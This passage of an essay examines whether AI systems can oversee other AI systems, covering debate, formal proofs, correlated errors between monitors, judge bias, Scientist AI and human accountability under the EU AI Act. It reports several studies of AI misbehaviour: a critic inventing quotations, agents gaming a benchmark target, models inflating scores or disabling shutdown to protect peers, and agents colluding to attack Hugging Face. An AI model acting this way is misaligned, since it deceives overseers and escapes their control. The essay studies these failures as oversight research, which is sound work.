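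Then they added a critic that was rewarded with whatever share of the judge's votes the solver lost. Accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without the critic and 77.3% when the training used an answer key. It also stayed near its peak, which matters more than the two-point gain because nobody can tell when to stop training without an answer key.

The critic also cheated. In early trials it won almost every debate by writing very long critiques, until the researchers limited them to 150 words. It invented quotations when the researchers deliberately weakened the judge. Letting the solver reply made up for much of the judge's weakness, so rebuttals may matter more in training than Elasky and colleagues found in testing.

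#### Human and AI judges

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) compared humans and weaker AI models as judges. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated little-known scientific topics, such as mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image molecules). The researchers chose human judges so that about half began with a mistaken general belief about the topic. The share of human judges who chose the correct statement rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after they read one debate. A conversation with a single advocate, who might be arguing for either side, didn't help.

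Among the AI judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 85% to 90%, but Gemma 3, a small open model, fell from 72% to 48%. The comparison isn't quite fair to AI, because the better models already knew most of the answers and had little room to improve. When the researchers instructed judges to hold a general belief that was false in half the cases, Gemini 2.5 Pro improved by about ten points, while several others hardly improved.

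Debate helped ordinary people more than most of the AI judges, which is some evidence against the view that humans are too weak to oversee AI. Even so, more than four in ten people still chose the wrong statement. Combining several people's votes, weighted by their confidence, raised accuracy to 65%. Discussion could make AI judges less accurate, because those in the minority tended to switch to the majority's answer whether or not it was right. Panels of seven that mixed different models did improve, however.

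Style can also sway human judges. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had 369 people read debates between AI models about detective stories. In most of the debates, one side used jargon, padding, logical fallacies or a misleading first impression. These tricks moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them, whether or not it was accusing the real culprit. The researchers had kept only manipulations that swayed at least one AI judge, so typical bad rhetoric may have less effect.

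Debate is still a research method. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) finds no documented case of a leading AI company using debate protocols in production.

### Proofs that a small program can check

A judge that can be persuaded is a poor match for a more capable debater. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) describes a protocol that makes persuasion irrelevant. A person accepts a model's answer only if it passes checks that each have a limited chance of letting a false claim through. If that chance is at most one half and the checks are independent, a false claim has less than a one-in-a-million chance of passing 20 checks.

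People can rely on a formal proof even if its author is dishonest or far more capable than they are. In a proof language such as Lean, every step must follow from the axioms or from earlier steps by one of a few fixed rules. A program called the kernel checks each step and rejects the proof if any step fails. The check doesn't depend on understanding why the proof works or on how persuasive its author is. People need to trust only the kernel, which is small enough for experts to examine line by line.

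In *Provably Safe Systems* (2023), Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro proposed that a powerful AI write both a program and a proof that the program meets its safety requirements. Computers would refuse to run any program without a valid proof. No method can determine, for every possible program, whether it is safe, but this one doesn't need to, because it rejects any program that lacks a proof.

AI wrote proofs on that scale in 2026, which largely resolves a doubt that was reasonable in 2023. In September, Anthropic published the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which dozens of agents under one researcher had written in 11 days. *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (Axiom Math, 2026) describes how, in October, dozens of agents took 24 days to produce a checked version of the classification of finite simple groups, a human proof of about 15,000 pages. The agents also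 found errors in the published arguments, most of them minor. Few people could have checked those pages by hand, but the kernel that checked the formal version is much simpler than the agents that wrote it.

### Stating "safe" as a theorem

The kernel confirms that a proof establishes the statement at the top of the file. People still have to check that this is the statement they want proved. That is easy for Fermat's Last Theorem. Its statement, that no positive whole numbers satisfy *a*^*n* + *b*^*n* = *c*^*n* when *n* is greater than 2, fits on one line, and mathematicians have agreed on its meaning for centuries. Nobody has a comparably short and agreed-upon way to state "this system will not harm people".

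According to *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple and colleagues, such a statement would require a specification of acceptable outcomes and a mathematical model of how the system's actions affect the world. A verifier then checks a proof that the system meets the specification, or probably does, if the world behaves like the model.

Even a speed limit shows how much depends on that condition. An engineer can prove that a car's software never requests more than 50 kilometres an hour. To prove that the car never exceeds 50, the engineer must also describe the brakes, the slope of the road and the sensor that measures speed. If the sensor calculates speed from the turning of the wheels, a car fitted with larger tyres will go faster than the software registers. The proof is still valid, but only for a car with the original tyres. For an AI that gives medical advice, the model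 of the world would have to include patients.

A specification can also be exact and still fail to capture what its writers want. Wen and colleagues gave their nine agents a precise target, the share of the gap that a method recovered. On the mathematics problems, one agent found that the most common answer was usually right and told the student to choose it without consulting the teacher. On the coding problems, another ran the programs to see which ones worked. Both scored well, though the task was supposed to test learning from a weak teacher. The researchers noticed and disqualified the entries, but a proof checker would not have rejected them, because the target didn't forbid either trick.

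Proof still helps by directing human effort to what people can judge. *Superintelligent Software Engineering* (2026) argues that when reviewers can no longer judge every change to a program, they can still judge the decisions and contracts that software checks each change against, because these are short, stable and far fewer. A regulator could work similarly for rules about things engineers control completely, such as which accounts an agent can pay or which files it can open. If a company's agent buys solvent, a proof could guarantee that the agent never orders more than 50 litres a month, but no proof about the agent could show whether the buyer intends to clean machinery with the solvent or make a weapon.

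## Whether AI overseers fail together with the systems they check

When no proof can settle whether an action is harmful, a regulator can get a second opinion from another AI overseer. How much this helps depends on whether the two overseers miss the same violations. Suppose each misses 10% of violations. If their errors are independent, the second overseer misses 10% of whatever got past the first, so 1% of violations get past both. If they miss the same violations, the second overseer catches nothing the first missed, and 10% still get past.

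Most pairs are somewhere in between. The correlation between their errors, written ρ, is 0 when the errors are independent and 1 when they always coincide. If each monitor misses a share *p* of violations, the share that both miss is

*p*² + ρ*p*(1 − *p*)

The first part is what independent monitors would both miss, and the second is what shared errors add. With *p* = 0.1 and ρ = 0.5, the total is 0.01 + 0.045, or 5.5%. The second monitor therefore misses 55% of what the first one misses, instead of 10%.

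More monitors help much less when their errors are correlated:

| Monitors | Violations that all miss, independent errors | Violations that all miss, ρ = 0.5 for each pair |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 5.5% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 3.9% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 2.4% |
| 10 | 1 in 10 billion | 1.3% |

The last three figures on the right assume a beta-binomial distribution, a common way to model shared errors. Some assumption is necessary because the correlation between pairs doesn't determine how often three or more monitors fail at once. For three monitors, any joint failure rate from 1% to 5.5% would fit the same pairwise correlation. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) reports that 17 models all failed on 5.2% of one set of mathematics problems, about two and a half times the rate predicted by an estimate from pairwise correlations. On a set of 130 graduate-level science questions,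 however, at least one of 52 models answered each question correctly.

It is therefore safer to measure joint failures directly. A regulator could plant 200 known violations and count how many get past both monitors. If each monitor misses 10% of violations, the expected count is 2 when their errors are independent and 11 when their errors have a correlation of 0.5.

### How often models make the same mistake

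*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measures how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. Across 71 models and 14,042 four-option questions, they did so 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the wrong options. On a second set, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% for random choice. When 20 models rated how well résumés fitted job descriptions, their departures from human ratings were also strongly correlated.

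An overseer is also more likely to approve a system's wrong answers if the two tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose an agent and its overseer each get 10% of four-option questions wrong, and the overseer approves an answer only if it would have chosen the same one. If their errors were independent, the overseer would approve about 3% of the agent's wrong answers (10% × 1/3). With an error correlation of 0.5, the overseer would be wrong on 55% of the questions the agent got wrong. If they chose the same wrong option in 60% of those cases, the rate Kim and colleagues measured, the overseer would approve 33% of the agent's wrong answers (55% × 60%).

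The problem seems to grow as models improve. Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models shared more errors, even after accounting for their developer, architecture and size. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* found the same trend among 130 models, comparing each only with models of similar accuracy from other developers. Its measure subtracts the agreement expected by chance, since two independent models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right on 81% of questions. Both studies tested models that are now old, mainly on multiple-choice questions, where mistakes are easy to define.

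*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports similar results on legal questions. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time, often because one wrong option was especially tempting. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of questions, but a vote can't identify which one.

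Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, converts the correlation into a number of independent votes. If *k* judges have an average error correlation of ρ, they are worth

*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)ρ)

independent judges. Kohli had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Their average correlation was 0.39, which makes them worth about 2.2 judges. However many similar models one added, the total could never exceed 1/0.39, or about 2.6. The nine reached 72% accuracy by majority vote, where independent judges with the same error rates would have reached about 94%. When all nine agreed, they were still wrong on 9% of items, so a unanimous panel is much weaker evidence than it looks. Many of these items also divide people, which makes "wrong" a little harsh, but an easier task with only two possible answers gave nearly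 the same number of effective votes.

AI models often fail together, but not always. In *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026), Claude's and Gemini's error scores on 62 tasks had a correlation of only 0.12, while the other leading models averaged 0.90 with one another. Claude and Gemini also performed best, so good models don't always make the same errors. In *SynthAVE* (2026), a panel of 21 judges was worth only about as much as 2.6 independent judges, but it still beat each of its members.

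### Why models err alike

Shared training data is the most obvious reason models would make the same errors. *The Digital Afterlife of Empires* (2026) put the same questions about 300 writing systems to models from four families. The models had different owners, architectures and training procedures, but all had learned from text on the public web. Their errors were nearly the same in direction and size. This result is consistent with shared data being the cause, but a proper test would have to train similar models on different data.

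Developers also use similar methods. Kim and colleagues found more shared errors between models with the same base architecture. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* found that the trend towards shared errors was stronger among models with extra training to follow instructions. An unusual architecture did not seem to be enough to prevent it.

Models also learn from one another's output, as when a developer trains a new model on an older one's answers. A mistake can then pass from one company's model to another's. There is less evidence for this. *RoPoLL* (2026) found that 13 judges' scores correlated at 0.71 on average on a dataset labelled by GPT-4, but at 0.49 on two datasets labelled by people. The judges may have learned GPT-4's standards, but the datasets also differ in other ways.

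### Judges that favour similar models

An overseer that shares a system's mistakes tends to overrate it. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, nine models graded the written answers of 39 models without an answer key. One large Alibaba model marked 71% of answers correct for a smaller model from the same family and 67% for a Llama model from Meta. But the Llama model did better on a multiple-choice version of the test, scoring 51% against 41%. All nine judges gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves. This effect shrank but persisted after the researchers controlled for accuracy. Kim and colleagues add that a judge underrates models that are better than it is, because it marks down correct answers that it would have got wrong.

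*Play Favorites* (2025) found that GPT judges and Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured their own answers even after controlling for quality. The control matters because a good model may prefer its own answers because they are better. They also favoured models from their own families. Llama and Mistral models showed no family bias, and one small Llama model scored its own answers unusually harshly.

*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) compared the rank each medical answer got from the model that wrote it with the rank the same answer got from outside judges. Every model ranked its own answer higher than the outside judges did, and favoured answers from other models in its family by about as much. Hiding the models' names made almost no difference, so the judges probably favour a familiar kind of answer even when they aren't told which model wrote it.

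Auditors in other fields avoid checking their own work, and AI overseers should too. *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026) found that ten leading models rated an action more leniently when the conversation presented it as their own. The bias was strongest for actions the model had just generated and much weaker or absent for actions by people or other models. A company can avoid much of this bias by running the monitor in a separate conversation. This helps less against family bias, in which a model favors models from its own family. That bias matters because OpenAI has used its own models to monitor its agents, and Anthropic has used Claude to review Claude's transcripts.

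### Whether models shield one another

An overseer could also recognize a violation and conceal it. *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (Kahn, 2026) describes experiments on this by a team led by Dawn Song at the University of California, Berkeley. The team gave seven leading models jobs at a fictional company, where each had to evaluate another model or manage its files. Doing the job faithfully would lead to the other model's shutdown, and nobody told the models to prevent that.

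All seven models sometimes protected the other model. Some inflated its scores or disabled the shutdown mechanism, and some graded honestly only when they thought people were watching. Google's Gemini 3 Flash disabled the mechanism in 99.7% of trials when it had a good working history with the other model. Claude Haiku 4.5 tended to refuse openly and argue that the other model deserved an appeal, and open refusal is easier for a regulator to deal with.

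These scenarios were contrived, so the percentages are a poor guide to how often this would happen at work. Google DeepMind had reported that in earlier cases, models resisted their own shutdown largely because prompts stressed the importance of the goal, and that the resistance almost vanished without those prompts. Song replied that her team's prompts contained no such language. Her team also saw the behaviour in software that companies use to build agents, but the situation was still invented.

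*Peer preservation in LLMs* repeated the core experiments with five of the models. In most scenarios the results pointed in the same direction as the originals, but their size varied. Gemini 3 Flash's rates differed from the original ones by more than 20 percentage points. The replication also replaced the AI colleague with a human employee who would be fired after a low score, and the four models tested protected the person about as much. This looks more like a general reluctance to get a colleague removed than loyalty among machines, but an overseer that falsifies its reports for either reason is still a bad one. Since the models protected trusted colleagues most, a regulator could rotate overseers, as financial regulators rotate auditors, and avoid telling them what a low score will trigger.

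Agents have also colluded outside studies of collusion. In summer 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on a very hard cybersecurity test, each meant to work alone. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) reports that about 1,200 of them found one another on a message board that one agent had created. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and roughly 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt spent six days at OpenAI examining what happened. Their *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) confirms that the agents coordinated the hack over several days on an unauthorized board.

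OpenAI had not asked any of these agents to oversee the others, so the incident is only indirect evidence about overseers. But it does show that checking agents one at a time can miss what they do together, just as a single bank can miss the criminal who splits deposits among ten. Oxford Engineering's *How can we tell when AI agents are secretly colluding?* describes a technique that could help detect secret cooperation by examining the inner workings of several agents together.

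### Who guards the guardians

If an AI overseer can err or deceive, it needs an overseer of its own, which needs another, and so on. This regress would hardly matter if the overseers' errors were independent, because each new layer would catch, say, 90% of the violations that earlier layers missed. But if every available model misclassifies the same 5% of violations as harmless, even a hundred layers will miss them.

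One way to end the regress is to give humans the ultimate say, as the Etzionis do. A person can overrule the overseers or switch them off, but someone who reads only their reports will miss whatever they all missed, so people need to examine some of the original cases themselves and form their own opinions. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found that language models' forecasting errors had a correlation of 0.77, which made three models equivalent to only about 1.3 independent forecasters. A community of human forecasters was much more accurate than the best of those models, but the paper warns that people may lose their independence as they rely more on AI tools.

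If people's errors do stay independent of the AI monitor's, a fairly poor human reviewer can catch more of what the monitor misses than a good second AI monitor would. Suppose the first monitor misses 10% of violations. If a person reviews the same cases and misses 30%, with independent errors, 3% of violations get past both. If a second AI monitor reviews them instead and misses only 10%, but its errors have a correlation of 0.5 with the first monitor's, 5.5% get past both. A person can review far fewer cases than an AI monitor, so it makes sense to choose those cases at random or concentrate on the most serious.

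The regress can also end in something simple enough to verify completely, such as the kernel that checks formal proofs. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) recommends fixed mechanical checks for systems that improve themselves on an AI judge's verdicts. A judge that is occasionally wrong can advise but shouldn't make the final decision, because the system can learn to exploit its mistakes, as the Mechanic could with the Inspector. A second AI judge has the same problem. Mechanical checks are also by far the cheapest part of such a system. They can confirm that an agent left a test file alone or stayed under a spending limit, but not that its advice to a patient was sensible.

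Finally, the overseers can check one another, with none at the top. In *Agents-as-Peers* (2026), 12 agents set each other tasks, answered them and graded the answers. On two benchmarks with known answers, the grades closely tracked real accuracy, and on one of them they tracked it better than the agents' self-grades did. The grades also depended partly on whether the graders could see who wrote an answer. Mutual checking works when at least one overseer notices what the others missed, so it needs variety among the overseers more than the other two solutions do.

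### Deliberate diversity

Hernández-Espinosa, Abrahão and colleagues propose a more radical kind of variety in *Neurodivergent Influenceability as a Contingent Solution to the AI Alignment Problem* (2025; corresponding author Hector Zenil). They argue that any AI general enough to match human intelligence is subject to the same limits as Turing's programs, so nobody can guarantee that it will always serve human aims. A controlling system would be subject to those limits too, so "no finite hierarchy of control" can provide the guarantee. They conclude that people should stop relying on perfect alignment and cultivate many competing AI systems with different, partly conflicting goals. People could then side with the friendliest systems, and no single system would dominate.

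The first step has the same weakness as the proof about harm checkers, because ruling out a guarantee doesn't rule out a system that is very unlikely to fail.

In the second step, Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues say the chance that all the agents turn harmful at once falls exponentially as their number grows, assuming the agents are independent. If each of ten agents has a 10% chance of turning harmful, the chance that all do is one in 10 billion with independence, but 1.3% under the correlated model in the table above. With independence, however, the chance that at least one turns harmful is 65%. Diversity therefore makes a universal failure less likely but makes it more likely that at least one agent turns harmful. Whether that is an improvement depends on whether the other agents can stop the harmful one, which is plausible for a fraudulent payment and doubtful for a released pathogen.

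The experiment doesn't settle whether AI overseers fail together with the systems they check, because none of the models had to stop another from doing anything. Several models debated questions such as how to stop people from exploiting nature, while a person and two deliberately provocative models tried to change their opinions. Open models expressed a wider range of views than commercial ones, probably because of the commercial models' safeguards.

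#### Diversity with few suppliers

A regulator that wants varied overseers will probably have to choose among a handful of companies' models. Buying from more than one company helps somewhat. In *SynthAVE*, where the judges checked product data, errors had a correlation of 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 between families. If two monitors each missed 10% of violations and their errors had the same correlations, 5.8% of violations would get past both monitors if they came from the same family and 4.1% if they came from different families, compared with 1% if their errors were independent.

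A different brand does not guarantee a different model either. Kim and colleagues found that a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public connection between the two models. The study used two question sets. On the one that covered more models, sharing a developer raised agreement on errors by only about seven percentage points, from a typical level of 40%. Most of the overlap in errors would therefore remain even if many more companies supplied models.

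Shared errors also hurt people whom the models wrongly reject. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 employers that each picked a model at random to rank applicants and interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with 0.3% if the rankings had been random (0.75^20). Some of those applicants were presumably unsuitable, and good recruiters would have rejected them too. But a well-qualified applicant whom one model misjudges can't count on the next employer's model to judge them correctly. A company that an AI overseer wrongly accuses might have the same trouble if another model hears its appeal.

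AI overseers may be more independent of each other if they check different evidence than if they are just different brands of model. One monitor could read an agent's messages, a second could examine its internal activity, and ordinary software could compare its payments with the bank's records. A misleading message might fool several language models at once without changing the bank's records.

### Scientist AI

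Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, wants to build an overseer that has no goals of its own and so no reason to deceive anyone or protect another system. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) call it Scientist AI in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*. It combines a world model, which proposes theories to explain data, with an inference machine, which uses those theories to estimate the probability that a statement is true. Used as a guardrail, it would estimate the chance that an agent's proposed action causes a given harm, and the system would block the action if that chance exceeded a limit set by people.

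Bengio now works on the design at LawZero, a nonprofit where he is scientific director. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) explains how training is supposed to keep goals out:

- The training data distinguishes "someone claimed X" from "X is true". The system learns to explain why people say things, including things they say to get their way, without adopting their aims or taking their opinions as facts.
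- Training never rewards the system for what happens in the world as a result of its answers. A forecast that causes a bank run earns nothing extra for having come true, so the system has no incentive to manipulate people.

Ordinary language model training does neither, and LawZero argues that imitating people and earning rewards for approved answers can each give a model unwanted goals.

LawZero published a mathematical safety case in July 2026. It mainly argues that the system could cause serious harm only by coordinating dishonesty across many separate answers. Training does not push the system toward this, and it penalizes the inaccurate probabilities such a plan would require. Under the stated conditions, the chance of ending up with a dangerous system is extremely small.

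The case for Scientist AI is still mostly theoretical. LawZero has proposed experiments to test its assumptions. Later in July, LawZero (2026) announced that Nvidia had donated computing resources, which LawZero called essential to training and evaluating the core components at scale. It is not yet known whether a system trained this way can understand the most capable agents well enough to judge their plans. The conditions in the proof may also fail in practice, because real training only approximates the ideal solution the mathematics describes.

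Even with a perfectly honest predictor, people face a difficult choice about how much risk to allow. If the limit for each action is a one-in-10,000 chance of serious harm, and agents take a million actions just below it, about 100 will cause serious harm. A stricter limit would reduce the harm but block more useful work. People also have to define "harm", which is no easier here than in a formal proof.

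The safety case covers hidden goals in the predictor itself. LawZero says it does not cover deliberate misuse, one-off honest mistakes, or larger agents built on top of the predictor. Scientist AI can still share honest mistakes with other models because it would learn from much the same human record, and telling claims apart from facts doesn't supply facts that the record lacks. An agent trained against the guardrail's verdicts could learn to exploit these mistakes, even if the guardrail was honest.

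## Who sets the rules and answers for an AI overseer

A guardrail like Bengio's would still need people to decide how much risk is acceptable, and so would even an overseer that never made a mistake. Goal-line cameras in football are extremely accurate, but people made the rule that the whole ball has to cross the line. The referee awards the goal, and a league can stop using the cameras.

Suppose a government's AI overseer blocks a charity's payment to a foreign hospital because the hospital's name resembles one on a sanctions list. Officials put the name on the list and decided how close a match had to be to block a payment. If the hospital is innocent, someone needs the power to correct the record and release the money. The charity needs somewhere to complain, and if patients died during the delay, their families will want to know who is responsible and will need someone to sue. More accurate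 software would make such cases rarer, but someone would still have to be accountable when they happened.

It isn't obvious who would be responsible, since nobody in an AI supply chain has all the information. Treating the AI as an employee or a machine doesn't solve the problem, because responsibility for either usually depends on whether the harm was foreseeable. Reed and colleagues would keep the business that uses the AI primarily responsible, and give its suppliers a share that reflects their contribution, knowledge, control and ability to prevent the harm. An overseer adds another supplier to the chain and gives companies a new excuse. A bank whose AI agent makes an illegal payment, for example, can say that the overseer approved it. Legislators could remove that excuse by stating that approval is no defence.

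### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The oversight measures must suit the system's risks, its autonomy and the setting in which it is used. The provider builds some measures into the system and tells the organization using it which others to adopt. A separate article requires that organization to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

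| What Article 14 says a person must be able to do | What this could mean for an overseer that blocks payments |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's abilities and limits, and notice malfunctions | Staff know its error rates and notice if blocked payments suddenly double |
| Remain aware of the tendency to over-rely on it | Staff expect some verdicts to be wrong |
| Interpret its output correctly | Staff know whether a score of 0.8 means an 80% chance of fraud |
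| Disregard, override or reverse its output | An official can release a blocked payment |
| Interrupt it so that it halts in a safe state | An official can switch it off without causing a disaster |

The last requirement is harder to meet for an overseer than for most machines, because when someone switches an overseer off, the agents it was checking must either stop or continue unchecked. A regulator has to decide in advance which should happen, and might sensibly let agents continue handling office email but stop them from ordering dangerous chemicals.

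Article 14 of the EU AI Act applies to an AI overseer only if the overseer is itself a high-risk system. The Act's high-risk list includes programs that help judges assess evidence and programs that monitor employees' performance, but probably not programs that check another company's chatbot. If the system being overseen is high-risk, though, the Act requires that "natural persons" be able to oversee it. An AI overseer can help those people but can't legally replace them, so the literal version of "only AI can regulate AI" conflicts with EU law. The EU has postponed the high-risk duties, so these requirements aren't binding yet.

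The article's strictest rule covers remote biometric identification, such as recognizing faces in a crowd. At least two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although the law allows exceptions for police and border control. Two officers who both see the software's suggested match may still make the same mistake.

### When sign-off becomes a formality

In experiments, even experts have relied too much on automated advice. In 2023 Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. Some of the suggestions were deliberately wrong. Very experienced radiologists classified 82% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 46% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, accuracy fell from 80% to 20%.

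People also miss what a machine fails to flag. In a simulated flight task that Linda Skitka and colleagues ran in 1999, participants without an automated aid responded to 97% of certain events, while those whose aid failed to point out the same events responded to 59%. An official who reads only an overseer's alarms would miss even more.

Heavy workloads make real review less likely. ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at Cigna, a US health insurer, had rejected more than 300,000 claims in two months with the help of a computer system, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. That would hardly be enough time to open a patient's file. Cigna disputed the account and said the system sped up payment for routine procedures.

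Adding a person doesn't necessarily improve accuracy, even when the person tries. In 2024, Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues combined the results of 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. The combination tended to help when the person was the better judge and hurt when the AI was. A person may therefore make a very accurate AI overseer slightly less accurate. That could be worth accepting, but only if the person actually corrects mistakes and takes responsibility.

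In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green, a scholar of technology and public policy, examined 41 such policies and made two criticisms. The first is that people mostly can't do what the policies ask of them, such as recognizing which of an algorithm's outputs are wrong. The second is that the policies do harm by making a flawed algorithm look safe, so that an agency can adopt it and blame the front-line employee who failed to correct it. Green wants agencies to justify using an algorithm at all and to show evidence that the proposed human oversight works. The public would review this justification before the agency could use the algorithm.

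His first criticism has strong experimental support. It is a serious problem for Article 14, which asks people to be aware of over-reliance, because being aware of a bias doesn't remove it. His remedy is slower than the technology, since evidence about how well staff supervise one model may not apply to the model that replaces it six months later. An agency could still run a short trial with planted errors after each major update.

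European data protection law restricts decisions that software makes alone, and a person's signature doesn't always exempt a decision from those restrictions. In December 2023 the EU's highest court ruled that producing a credit score can count as such a decision if a lender "draws strongly" on the score. That remains true if the lender's employee merely approves the result. Reed and colleagues say that businesses are responsible for preventing rubber-stamping through training and through how they organize the work. The mammography results suggest that how the work is organized matters more, because those radiologists had plenty of training.

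### What people can still decide

If an overseer judges a million actions a day, people can't review each one, but they can set the threshold for blocking. Let *p* be the probability that an action breaks a rule, *H* the harm if it does and the overseer allows it, and *C* the cost of blocking a harmless action. Blocking is the better choice when *pH* is greater than (1 − *p*)*C*, which means when

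*p* > *C* / (*C* + *H*)

If a wrongly blocked payment costs €20 and a fraudulent one costs €1,980, the overseer should block any payment with more than a 1% chance of fraud. If wrongly blocking a chemical order costs €100 but a poisoning would cost €10 million, the threshold is about one in 100,000. Whoever sets these costs decides millions of cases in advance. Putting a price on a poisoning is a political judgement, and a legislature or an official answerable to one can take weeks to make it.

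The formula works only if the overseer's probabilities are roughly right, which people can check by sampling. Suppose reviewers examine 1,000 randomly chosen actions that the overseer allowed and find 20 violations. The true rate is then probably between 1% and 3%. At five minutes per action, the review takes about 83 hours, even if the overseer allowed a billion actions. But random sampling is poor at finding rare violations. If one allowed action in 10,000 breaks a rule, a sample of 1,000 has a 90% chance of containing no violations, so reviewers should also check more of the actions that could do the most damage.

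Reviewers should judge each case before they see the overseer's verdict, or they may copy it. Managers can measure the reviewers' performance by planting known violations. Airports do this with X-ray screening, where software inserts images of weapons into pictures of ordinary luggage.

Appeals involve people in cases where they have information the overseer lacks. The charity, for example, can prove that its hospital has no connection with the sanctioned organization. If an overseer blocks 10,000 actions a day, 2% of them are appealed, and each appeal takes half an hour, 13 people could hear all the appeals. They would need the power to reverse decisions, and to do so soon enough for the reversal to be useful.

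A right of appeal can also shift too much work onto the people affected. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, used software far simpler than AI to average people's yearly income, and then claimed that many had received too much in benefits. People had to disprove the claims, sometimes with payslips that were years old. The government demanded about A$1.7 billion from more than 400,000 people before it conceded that the method was unlawful. Appeals can also miss violations that an overseer wrongly allowed, because the victims may not know about them.

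The last job is shutting the system down, which people can do only if they notice a fault in time. In August 2012 a faulty trading program at the US firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. Before the market opened, Knight's computers had sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error, but nobody had set these up as alerts or acted on them. When a fault can do damage this fast, simple software should stop the system automatically at a limit people have set. People can then decide when it is safe to restart.

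### Delegating public power to machines

If people keep these jobs, an agency might lawfully leave the individual decisions to a machine. Cary Coglianese, a legal scholar, and David Lehr made the best-known case for this under US law in *Regulating by Robot* (2017). They argued that existing doctrines could accommodate machine learning in both individual decisions and the writing of regulations, as long as humans direct it.

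Under the nondelegation doctrine, Congress must supply an "intelligible principle" when it hands its power to others, and courts have accepted principles as vague as regulating in the public interest. Coglianese and Lehr argue that machine learning easily meets this test, because someone must state the program's objective in mathematical form. Courts are more suspicious when Congress gives power to private parties, who may use it for their own benefit, but a program has no interests of its own. It is more like a measuring instrument, and officials remain responsible for how they use it.

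Another doctrine, due process, requires fair procedures. US courts weigh the individual's stake, the risk of error, how much extra procedures would reduce that risk, and the government's costs. A program that makes fewer mistakes than officials could do well on this test. Agencies must also give reasons for their actions. Coglianese and Lehr think an agency could often satisfy courts by disclosing the program's objective, data and test results, even if nobody can trace each internal step.

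Their argument applies better to a 2017 program that predicts which aircraft need inspection than to a language model. Developers train a language model on other objectives, then tell it in ordinary words to "block unlawful payments" instead of defining that goal mathematically. This leaves much of the interpretation to the model. The experiments in which models falsified scores to save a colleague also make it harder to treat an overseer as a neutral tool.

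Critics say an AI overseer can be accurate on average and still treat a person unfairly. A charity told that the overseer was right about 99% of 100,000 payments still doesn't know why its own payment failed, so it can't contest the reason. In 2017 a federal judge allowed Houston teachers to pursue a due process claim because they had no meaningful way to check the scores their school district had used to decide whom to dismiss. A private company produced the scores and kept its formula secret. The district later agreed not to dismiss teachers over scores they couldn't verify.

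Turning law into software can also shift power to unelected people. In *Technological Due Process* (2008), the legal scholar Danielle Citron describes how programmers put more than 900 incorrect rules into Colorado's public benefits system. Some of these rules cut off benefits that the law allowed. The state legislature had not voted for any of the changes. Mundie's wiki would have the same weakness if the people entering a country's rules simplified them.

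Germany's position falls between that of Coglianese and Lehr and that of their critics. Its law on administrative procedure allows a machine to issue an official decision without human involvement, but only if another law permits it and the decision involves no discretion. A fixed charge for a late tax return could qualify, but a decision about whether two names are similar enough to freeze a hospital's money probably couldn't.

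Roy Heidelberg's *Nobody's Decision* (2026) makes a more general objection. Heidelberg, a scholar of public administration, agrees that "to regulate or control AI, we will need AI", but regards this as a trap that governments built for themselves. He argues that modern society came to demand more order and control than people could provide, and that early AI researchers such as Herbert Simon, who also studied organizations, were looking for a way to supply it. AI was partly meant to perfect transparency, accountability and regulation, the tools that governments now want to use on AI. He calls the problem iatrogenic, a medical term for harm caused by treatment. Using AI to control AI makes society more dependent on it and leaves open the question "who controls the controller?"

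The history fits Simon better than it fits today's language models, which companies developed largely to sell. Heidelberg's point about dependence is stronger. An agency that has dismissed its inspectors can't easily overrule its overseer or switch it off, even if it has the legal power to do so. But dependence is a matter of degree, and an agency could measure how dependent it is by working without the overseer for a week each year. Heidelberg proposes nothing like this because he thinks the urge to find technical solutions is part of the problem. His argument gives governments a reason to keep trained people and working alternatives, but it doesn't establish his subtitle's claim that no one can regulate a rogue AI.

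### When two countries' rules conflict

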